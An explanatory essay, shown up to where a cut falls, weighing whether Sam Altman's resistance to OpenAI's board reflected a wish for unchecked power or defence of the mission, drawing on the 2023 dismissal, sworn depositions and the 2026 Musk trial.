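# What resistance to board oversight shows about an AI leader's wish for power

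## The OpenAI board, its powers and the November 2023 crisis

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who had helped found the organization eight years earlier. Within five days Altman was back in the job, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Former directors have since testified that his resistance to their oversight was one reason for the dismissal.

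People who have studied the affair disagree about what Altman's resistance to the board shows. Some think he wanted authority that nobody could check. Others think he was a founder defending his organization's purpose against directors who had made a mistake and handled it badly. Still others think employees and investors decided the outcome, regardless of what Altman wanted. Altman told a jury in 2026 that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans in every area (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

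### Why a nonprofit controlled the company

Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a charity. Its certificate of incorporation is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in that state. Under the certificate, OpenAI's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. Its property belongs irrevocably to its charitable purposes, and no director, officer or other private person may profit from its income or assets.

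Donations turned out to be too small for this. When OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, it said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while keeping the mission first (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore set up OpenAI LP as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit and the nonprofit would own everything above it. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

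*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), describes how the nonprofit kept control through a chain of companies. The nonprofit owned a small entity that had authority to run OpenAI LP as its general partner. The same entity managed a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board therefore directed the whole group. Investors in that subsidiary signed an agreement advising them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation."

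OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, whereas directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Investors agreed in writing that they could lose some or all of their stake because of the mission. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in OpenAI LP, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft invested billions of dollars without getting a board seat, as BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* recounts. Investors still had informal leverage because they could withhold future funding, and Microsoft could also withhold the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on (Fortune, 2023).

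This arrangement largely lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI converted the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business.

### What the directors could do

The bylaws in the registration papers took effect in January 2016. Under them, the board held all the corporation's powers and could delegate them only under its ultimate direction. The chief executive ran the business subject to the board's control. The board could remove the chief executive or any other officer with or without cause, subject to any rights under an employment contract. Each director could inspect the books and records for any purpose reasonably related to a director's work.

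OpenAI's bylaws set a separate procedure for removing directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its board, so the bylaws gave that role to "members" and made the serving directors the only members. Only members could elect directors or remove them, again with or without cause. They could do so without a meeting or advance notice if a majority signed a written consent. Dismissing the chief executive was harder because it was a board decision. It required either a meeting, with 48 hours' notice to every director by phone or electronic message, or the written consent of every director.

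Together, these rules let a majority act without notice. Four of six directors could sign a consent removing the other two and then, as the entire board, agree unanimously to dismiss the chief executive. The board's announcement of Altman's departure does not describe the procedure, so this is only what the 2016 text would have allowed. The members had probably amended that text by 2023, since it capped the board at seven directors and OpenAI listed eight in March 2019.

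No outsider could vote a director out. The directors elected one another, and The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the board as answerable only to itself. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticize this design because OpenAI took money from people who wanted a profit, then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up for the mission. State officials could still step in. Aprill and colleagues explain that a charity must typically notify regulators if it wants to change its purposes or dissolve, though they doubted that regulators had the budgets to do much.

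### The five days

The board had six members in early November 2023. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

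Newsday names three directors who had left the board earlier in 2023: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Had they all stayed, the board would have had nine members, and a majority would have been five. With six members, a majority was four, so the three outsiders needed only one executive to join them, and Sutskever provided the fourth vote.

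- **November 17.** The board announces that Altman is leaving as chief executive and as a director. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman loses the chairmanship and resigns from the company within hours.
- **November 18.** The directors discuss bringing Altman back.
- **November 19.** Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's offices. The talks fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as chief executive.
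- **November 20.** Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sign a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigns, and Sutskever signs too.
- **November 21–22.** The two sides agree on Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lose their seats. Altman does not regain his own, and accepts an investigation into his conduct.

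Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after that investigation ended.

The board announced that, after a "deliberative review process," it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no other reason and no examples. Over the following weekend, the company told employees that the cause was a "breakdown in communications," not malfeasance or anything related to OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices, according to a second Fortune article (2023). Both statements concern what the directors were able to find out, and both could describe either one serious deception or a long run of small omissions.

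### What counts as resisting oversight

Board oversight is the directors' power to be informed about what the chief executive does, to question and overrule it, and to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors formally held all these powers. The power to be informed is the most fragile, because directors who are not on the staff learn most things from people who are. The bylaws sensibly protect directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, but oversight then depends heavily on the officers' candor.

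A power motive is a wish for control for its own sake, or for control that nobody else can veto. Somebody who wants control only as a means to another goal, such as getting a technology built safely, does not have a power motive in this sense. From outside, the two motives can look identical for years, until giving up control would serve the goal better. At that point, a person who cared only about the goal would give up control.

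Accounts of November 2023 tend to treat "resisting the board" as a single thing, and it covers conduct of quite different kinds.

The board's announcement was about withholding information. This undermines oversight because directors cannot question or overrule what they have not heard about, and it happens before anyone's job is in dispute. A chief executive might withhold information to avoid interference, but haste or an honest belief that a matter was too small for the board would produce some of the same gaps.

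Resisting dismissal is, on its own, weak evidence that an executive wants to be free of oversight in general. Many executives will fight a dismissal they think is unfair, including some who have told their directors everything. A person can accept that a board has the right to dismiss them and still believe it has used that right badly.

Of these acts, changing who the directors are has the longest-lasting effect, because the new directors hold all the board's powers from then on, including the power to dismiss. It is also the hardest to attribute to one person. Under the 2016 bylaws only directors could elect directors, so Altman had no vote once he was off the board, and the people he had fallen out with had to approve their own replacements. The change came about through pressure, and Altman, the staff, Microsoft and other investors were all applying it.

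### The evidence and the Musk trial

For months the public had little information beyond the board's announcement and what insiders told reporters. More has come out since, but its quality varies widely.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The full findings remain private, so outsiders know very little of the reasoning. In 2025 lawyers in a lawsuit brought by Musk took depositions, or sworn pretrial testimony, from witnesses including Sutskever, who had compiled a long memo on Altman's conduct for the other directors. Witnesses risk penalties for lying in a deposition, so their answers carry more weight than remarks to a reporter, but these witnesses were recalling events from two years earlier and answering questions chosen by the parties' lawyers. In April 2026 The New Yorker published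 an investigation based on internal documents and interviews. Its reporters could pursue matters irrelevant to any lawsuit, but their sources were not under oath, and people involved dispute parts of the story or do not remember them as told.

The last body of evidence is the trial, held in Oakland, California, over three weeks in April and May 2026. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He wanted Altman removed from the board, the for-profit structure undone, and up to $150 billion paid for charitable use (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk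 had known this, and that he was suing because he could not have sole control of the company. Almost every witness to the founding years had a stake in one of these accounts.

Toner and McCauley testified about the decision to dismiss Altman, and Musk's lawyers used the episode to attack his credibility. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jurors that if they could not believe Altman, the defendants could not win. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the documents and every other important witness backed Altman, and that nothing and nobody backed Musk. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports both speeches.

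On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that, according to the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the accusations. No court has ruled on whether the former directors' sworn testimony about Altman is true, so it remains unproven, and OpenAI's victory does not clear him.

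Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his promise to go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that he has filed an appeal. Any appeal would first have to challenge the finding on the time limit, a question of fact on which Rogers thought substantial evidence supported the jury. If that challenge succeeded, it would reopen the claims about the charity, which depend on what the founders promised Musk in OpenAI's first years and whether Altman and Brockman later broke those promises or profited unjustly. Altman's candor with his directors in 2023 mattered in the case only to his credibility as a witness, and a second jury could reach a verdict without deciding how candid he had been.

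## The case that Altman wanted authority without a check

The ambition reading is the view that Altman resisted his directors because he wanted authority that nobody could check. Most of the people whose accounts support it worked closely with him, and several have repeated those accounts under oath. They object more to his conduct in the years before his removal, when they say he kept the board from doing its work, than to his fight to get his job back.

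### What his accusers say

In May 2024, after WilmerHale had finished its investigation, Toner told the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had made the board's job very difficult for years "by withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes by lying outright (Fortune, 2024). She said he had a convenient explanation for each incident, which kept the directors from acting for a long time. By the end, she said, the four who voted to dismiss him could no longer believe what he told them.

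Toner repeated the charge in video testimony at the Musk trial. She told the jury that no single event caused Altman's dismissal and that the directors had seen a pattern in "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (quoted in Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, spoke of "buckets of concerns", which were resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. She testified that Altman's behavior had set off "repeated crisis events" and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). When she joined, she had been cautiously optimistic that the nonprofit structure could withstand pressure from investors. But the structure only worked if the company's leaders kept the board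 informed.

Both former directors described what Altman did, but in these statements neither explained why he did it. Toner came closest when she talked about learning of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She testified that this kind of thing led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). This falls short of showing that he wanted power, because a chief executive can find directors a nuisance and do little to help them without wanting to be free of them altogether.

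The claim about motive appears most plainly in The New Yorker's investigation, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. The reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, wrote that most of the people they interviewed saw in Altman "a relentless will to power" that set him apart even from other industrialists. They attributed the same judgment to Sutskever and to Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs its rival Anthropic. But the phrase is the reporters' own, and there is no mention of power in Sutskever's conclusion that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI" or in Amodei's statement that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

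An unnamed board member told the magazine that Altman was "unconstrained by truth" and had two traits that rarely occur together, a strong desire to be liked in any given interaction and "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving someone. thezvi, who is no admirer of Altman, thinks the two go together fairly often, since a person who wants every conversation to end pleasantly will tend to say whatever achieves that. He found the article mostly fair but written to make things look suspicious. If the board member's description is right, it partly weakens the case that Altman was seeking power, because someone who deceives people to be liked may have no plan to gain control.

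Altman rejects all of this. Testifying in May 2026, he disagreed with witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Besides this general denial, he has given narrower answers about some of the episodes his accusers describe.

### Sutskever's memo

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever explained how he came to write his memo to the three outside directors. He had been discussing Altman's conduct with them, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. On the first page of the 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He testified that he had thought dismissal was the appropriate response.

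Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to her about what the company's lawyer thought of a safety review. In another, he gave examples of executives Altman had supposedly set against each other, and in a third he alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman critical feedback. Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, disputes The New Yorker's account of that departure.

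Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, and he kept it from Altman. Sutskever testified that if Altman had found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

That answer may be the best testimony for the ambition reading. Sutskever had worked with Altman for eight years and sat on the board with him, and he expected Altman to defeat any attempt at oversight that Altman heard about. But Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." Anyone planning to remove a chief executive with loyal directors would want to keep the plan quiet, whatever that chief executive was like.

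The New Yorker describes about seventy pages of material, but Sutskever testified to 52. The larger figure probably combines two memos, since Sutskever said in his deposition that he had also written a similar memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board. thezvi summarizes the seventy pages as an argument that Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI, which fits this explanation. The Brockman memo would then be roughly 18 pages long, but this is an inference, because its length is not public and Musk's lawyers complained at the deposition that they had never received it.

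Sutskever confirmed the substance at trial, saying he had spent about a year gathering evidence and that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal" (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time, so he had no financial reason to damage its chief executive. He also said he had backed Altman's return in 2023 to keep the company from being destroyed.

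### Amodei's notes

Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020, when he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. His notes from his years at OpenAI are the other large collection of documents behind The New Yorker's article.

The most detailed episode dates from 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to keep the "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, which committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually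 made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he does not remember this.

Karen Hao's book on OpenAI reports that, after the deal, some of Amodei's team thought Microsoft had obtained more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had described to them, according to a Chinese article about the book, 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

The merger provision is weak evidence that Altman wanted power, because it gave an outside investor a veto over one of the biggest decisions OpenAI could ever face. Someone who wanted nobody above him would be reluctant to sign that, although he might have accepted it to get the money. If Amodei's account is accurate, the episode is better evidence about Altman's candor, because he conceded a point to a colleague, gave it up in a negotiation, and then denied giving it up.

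The notes also describe a meeting some months later. Altman called in Amodei and his sister and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying so. A person briefed on the exchange told The New Yorker that Altman then denied making the accusation. "You just said that," she replied. Altman says he remembers it somewhat differently, and that he accused the two only of "political behavior."

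Whichever version is right, this episode bears on control because it shows Altman watching for threats to his position, though he may have had reason to. Sutskever's memo refers to Amodei wanting to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he did not know Amodei's exact conditions but thought they were unfair. He complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected them, and said Altman should have rejected them outright.

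### What the directors did not know

Four of the episodes before the dismissal are about information that failed to reach the board, or reached it in the wrong form.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its directors beforehand, and Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things." Zilis, then a director, said the whole board "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). She called it the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, and OpenAI's lawyers pressed her in court on memories that had returned since her deposition, but her account matches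 Toner's on this point.

There is a fairly ordinary explanation for not telling the board about ChatGPT before its launch. OpenAI's staff reportedly thought of it as a low-key research preview, and a version of the underlying model had been available to developers since March 2022. Nobody needed to hide a product they expected few people to notice. This explains the launch well, but it explains the habit Toner described less well. The company's behavior after the directors objected also matters, because if they were as alarmed as Zilis says, Altman knew from then on that they wanted to hear about releases.

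According to The New Yorker, McCauley was leaving a board meeting when an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there (an early GPT-4, according to thezvi) without completing a required safety review. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the board and had not mentioned it. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time.

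Microsoft skipped the review, so the complaint against Altman is that he didn't tell the board. This omission was more serious than the one over ChatGPT because reviewing models before release was one of OpenAI's few formal safeguards, and a board responsible for the mission would obviously want to know that the company's largest investor had bypassed it. Altman may have been protecting the relationship with Microsoft, or may have thought the matter too minor or too embarrassing to raise, but a wish to keep the directors from interfering would also explain his silence.

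OpenAI ran a $175 million fund that invested in young AI companies. According to Entrepreneur, Toner complained that Altman never told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Altman testified at trial that he had never received any money from the fund and had only temporarily been its general partner, the party that legally controls such a fund. He explained that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the position to anyone else would have had bad tax consequences (Lopatto (2026)).

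His answer addresses the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but not his failure to disclose the arrangement. He could easily have told the board that it was made for tax reasons, and he would have lost nothing by doing so. Directors need to know who has an interest in a decision before they can decide who should vote on it. Zilis raised a separate conflict, which the directors could see. OpenAI was considering a deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She said the idea "felt super out of left field", because Helion had no official product yet.

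OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal body separate from the board of directors, that was supposed to review models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through it. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and came to believe that this was false. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth.

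Musk's lawyers put a stronger version to the jury, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied to others about whether it needed one. Their hired expert David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming the facts the lawyers gave him, and Sutskever, whose memo contained the accusation, could not support all of them. Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against the review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He added that he had since learned nothing that changed his view, only that secondhand knowledge calls for more investigation.

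Murati testified that Altman misreported a legal opinion to her. She was an executive, not a director, so on its face this was not a lie to the board, but it affects oversight indirectly because the directors also relied on OpenAI's internal reviews. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes on several occasions, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

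All four episodes are mainly evidence about Altman's candor. They are evidence of a power motive only if he kept quiet because the directors might otherwise have stopped him. That is plausible for India and GPT-4 Turbo, where an honest report could have led to delay or trouble with Microsoft. It is less plausible for the startup fund, and least plausible for ChatGPT.

### Who could overrule or remove him

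Other episodes concern the board's membership and its decisions, and these bear on control more directly.

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI and compared it unfavorably with Anthropic. She says Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board. Press accounts contain a more specific allegation, that Altman told a fellow director that McCauley wanted Toner gone when McCauley had said nothing like it.

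McCauley's opinion would have been useful because the vote was close. If the 2016 rule still applied, the three executives were one vote short of removing a director, and Toner was unlikely to vote for her own removal. A report that McCauley already favored it would have made the removal look settled to anyone who was hesitating. With Toner gone, the three executives would have been a majority of the remaining five directors.

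Altman could have wanted Toner off the board without a sinister motive. Sutskever, who would soon help dismiss Altman, thought her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI to publish. He discussed her departure with Altman and supported it at least once. Altman may not have been defending his job either, since the directors considering his dismissal had taken care to keep that from him. The alleged misquotation is more damaging. If it happened, Altman was using false information to change who oversaw him. Nothing else in the record before the dismissal comes as close to the conduct expected of a leader who wanted authority without a check. Toner has said that it badly damaged the directors' trust in him when they were already talking seriously about dismissing him.

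The private pact is harder to interpret. The New Yorker reported that when Altman became chief executive, he had a secret agreement with Brockman and Sutskever that he would get the title but resign if the two of them ever thought it necessary. All three confirmed that the pact existed. Altman disputes the magazine's description of it as a trade, saying that he took the job only because the others asked him to. Brockman called the pact informal and said that Altman offered to step down if they both asked, and insisted on it over their objections. "It was purely altruistic," Brockman said. The board learned of the pact later and was alarmed that its chief executive had in effect appointed a shadow board.

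Taken at face value, the pact is evidence against the claim that Altman wanted authority without a check, because he volunteered for one. But he chose the two people who held it, the directors did not know about it, and nobody could enforce it. It also required Brockman and Sutskever to agree, and they did not in November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Brockman resigned in protest. Altman may have been sincerely willing to answer to others, but only to people he trusted. Many founders feel that way, but a board exists partly so that chief executives do not choose their own overseers.

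When OpenAI was setting up its capped-profit company, Holden Karnofsky, then a board member, objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time show him voting against it, according to The New Yorker. A lawyer for the board warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the official record then showed an abstention, apparently without Karnofsky's consent. OpenAI says that several employees remember him abstaining, and it gave the magazine minutes that show this. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, which may affect how people weigh the story. Removing a dissent from the record would weaken the board's oversight, but thezvi quotes no claim that Altman ordered the change.

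### Murati's complaint about management

Murati gave some of the harshest testimony about Altman at the trial. She said he told one person one thing and the next person "completely the opposite", that he was "creating chaos", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others. She also said he pitted executives against one another and undermined her. Yet she described her criticism as "completely management related." She said she had a very hard job in a complicated organization and wanted him to lead clearly and stop getting in her way. She also wanted him to stay as chief executive, and after the directors dismissed him, she pressed them to justify the decision more fully.

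One could still read the conduct she described as deliberate. Executives who distrust one another are less likely to go to the board together, and a chief executive who alone hears every side has an advantage over all of them. The memo's accusation that Altman set his executives against each other therefore fits the view that he wanted power.

Murati's own explanation credited Altman with less political skill. She said he was slow to make decisions, avoided controversial ones entirely, and told people what they wanted to hear. Robertson and colleagues report that she said these problems continued after he came back, when most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. If Altman had been causing confusion to protect himself from that board, one might expect him to have done less of it once he was safe.

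Some of the memo's examples also fit her explanation better. In one section, Sutskever's example of lying was that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The New Yorker reports that Altman once allegedly offered the same job to two people. Such behavior is bad management and may well be dishonest, but it gave him no more authority than he already had. It also didn't keep executives from going to the board. Toner has said that two executives brought screenshots to the directors in October 2023 and told them they could not trust Altman and did not believe he could or would change (Gizmodo).

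### What Altman did during the five days

On November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was dismissing him. In Hao's account, Altman first responded by asking how he could help. He has since said that he was inclined to accept the decision until other people started to fight it.

Altman is less passive in The New Yorker's account of the following days. He flew home to San Francisco that day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" in his house. He says he broke off every evening at six for a round of Negronis and told the others to relax, because "whatever's gonna happen is gonna happen." He also says his phone records show him on calls for more than twelve hours a day. thezvi thinks these details contradict Altman's claim that he was ready to go quietly. They may not, since he could have accepted the decision on Friday afternoon and changed his mind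 by that night. But by the weekend he was plainly working to get his job back.

McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup." She was repeating what others had told the board, so her testimony is weak evidence of the exact words. If Altman did use them, he was claiming that the board had acted illegitimately, which goes further than saying it had made a mistake. At some point he also texted Murati, by then the interim chief executive, to ask if things were moving "directionally good or bad," and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

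Altman wanted the directors who had dismissed him to resign before he returned. People who think he was seeking power see this as the clearest evidence, because he was asking to remove the people who had just used their power to remove him. But a chief executive who thought he had been wronged might ask for the same thing, since it is difficult to work for directors who have publicly called you less than candid. Altman also settled for less than he wanted. D'Angelo, who had voted against him and had probably asked for Sutskever's memo, kept his board seat, while Altman returned without one and accepted an investigation. Someone who cared only about escaping oversight would have found those terms hard to accept, unless he expected the new board to be easier to work with.

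During a tense call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call told The New Yorker that he kept repeating, "This is just so fucked up," and then said, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying it. His critics take the remark about his personality as a refusal to be corrected, and that reading matches what the two executives had told the board in October. But it was a strange thing to say if he was maneuvering to regain power, because promising to change would have been easy and would have given the directors a reason to take him back.

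## The case that he was protecting the mission from a faulty dismissal

The mission reading is that Altman resisted his directors to protect OpenAI's purpose from a mistaken and badly run dismissal. Altman and OpenAI's lawyers hold this view, and some of their best evidence comes from Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal and regretted it within days. The view explains the fight over Altman's job much better than it explains his conduct in the years before, when his accusers say he was already withholding information from the board.

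### Altman's account of the dismissal

Altman told the jury in May 2026 that he had not been trying to deceive the board. *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026) quotes him as saying that his only aim had been to make safe AI and distribute it to humanity, and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings." He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026) and doubted that a lack of candor was the directors' full reason for it (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026).

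In Altman's telling, he accepted his dismissal, and the next morning the directors asked him to come back. He was so upset that he almost refused. But he believed the company and its mission were in danger, and decided he was "willing to run back into a burning building to try to save it." He thought it was the last chance to have an AI lab with OpenAI's mission and structure.

He did set conditions, including that the old directors leave and that the new board be a "stable" one that "would work with me", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer Molo pressed him on this in court, and said the conditions also included vetting the new directors with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. A board that "would work with me" could mean directors who raise their concerns with the chief executive before acting on them, or directors who will not oppose him. He had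 good reason to want the first kind, since his board had just dismissed him without a hearing, but it would be hard to tell from his choice of candidates which kind he wanted.

Altman has admitted some fault. In April 2026, days after The New Yorker published its investigation, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, and he responded with a blog post. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him saying he was not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which he said had led to a huge mess for the company. He was also not proud of being "conflict-averse", which he said had caused great pain for him and OpenAI.

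The apology is too general to settle any particular incident. Still, conflict aversion is a serious explanation for many of the complaints about his candor, and it fits Murati's description of him. If it is the right explanation, he kept things from the board more for his own comfort than to protect OpenAI's mission.

### What he has said about power

Altman's stated belief that no one person should control AGI goes back at least to 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit arm. Musk wanted a majority of the equity and control of the company, and promised his control would be temporary. Altman did not believe him. He testified that in his experience with startups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. When the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he gave what Altman called a "hair-raising" answer, that he might pass it on to his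 children.

Altman testified that Musk stopped giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter after he failed to get his way, and that this left the organization very short of money. People who think Altman is sincere about power can fairly point to this, because he gave up funding he needed when he refused Musk.

He also had a personal interest in the outcome. Molo said Altman had been "fixated" on becoming chief executive of the proposed company, and showed the court a message that Brockman and Sutskever had sent Altman during the negotiations. They wrote that they had not been able to trust his judgment throughout the process, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it affected his political goals. Altman told the court he had been considering running for governor of California. He would have turned Musk down whether he thought nobody should have such control or hoped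 to have it himself. His observation about startup leaders also applies to him, since by 2023 he was running one of the most successful companies in the world.

In June 2023, Altman told Bloomberg that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November, and he was back within five days. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he conceded that the board's legal power to dismiss him had not worked in practice and called this a failure of governance. He deserves some credit for saying so, although he had gained the most from the failure. By the time of the trial, he was again a member of the board that chooses the chief executive, and when Molo asked if he would ever fire himself, he said he had no current plans to do so.

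In his April 2026 blog post, he compared the struggle among AI companies to the "ring of power" in Tolkien's novels, arguing that people who have seen AGI coming cannot stop trying to control it. His answer was to share the technology widely "and for no one to have the ring." The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to have a voice but "not to have all the power." Wheatley's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in August he told the podcaster David Senra he worried that a handful of companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a say.

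In September, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief that running Y Combinator had taught him the limits of being in charge. Because the incubator owned only small stakes in its startups, he said, "at best you can govern", not rule. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) also reports that he defended OpenAI's complicated structure by saying the company must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. He said that if AI development had to slow down, he would be willing to tell investors that OpenAI was acting "extremely against your financial interest", and that he did not think this would be a hard decision.

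These statements are consistent, and there is no particular reason to doubt that Altman believes them. But most are about how much power one company or person should have over AI, and few address how much power directors should have over him. A chief executive can honestly fear a monopoly on AI and still resent being overruled by the board. The September remarks are a good example, because a chief executive who is free to defy investors has more discretion than most, and only the board is left to limit it.

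It is also easy to say that nobody should have too much power, and an ambitious person would have good reason to say it. Asked about this in his deposition, Sutskever said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", that choosing among such people is like choosing among politicians, and that it would be very hard for a saint to get that position.

### An inexperienced board in a hurry

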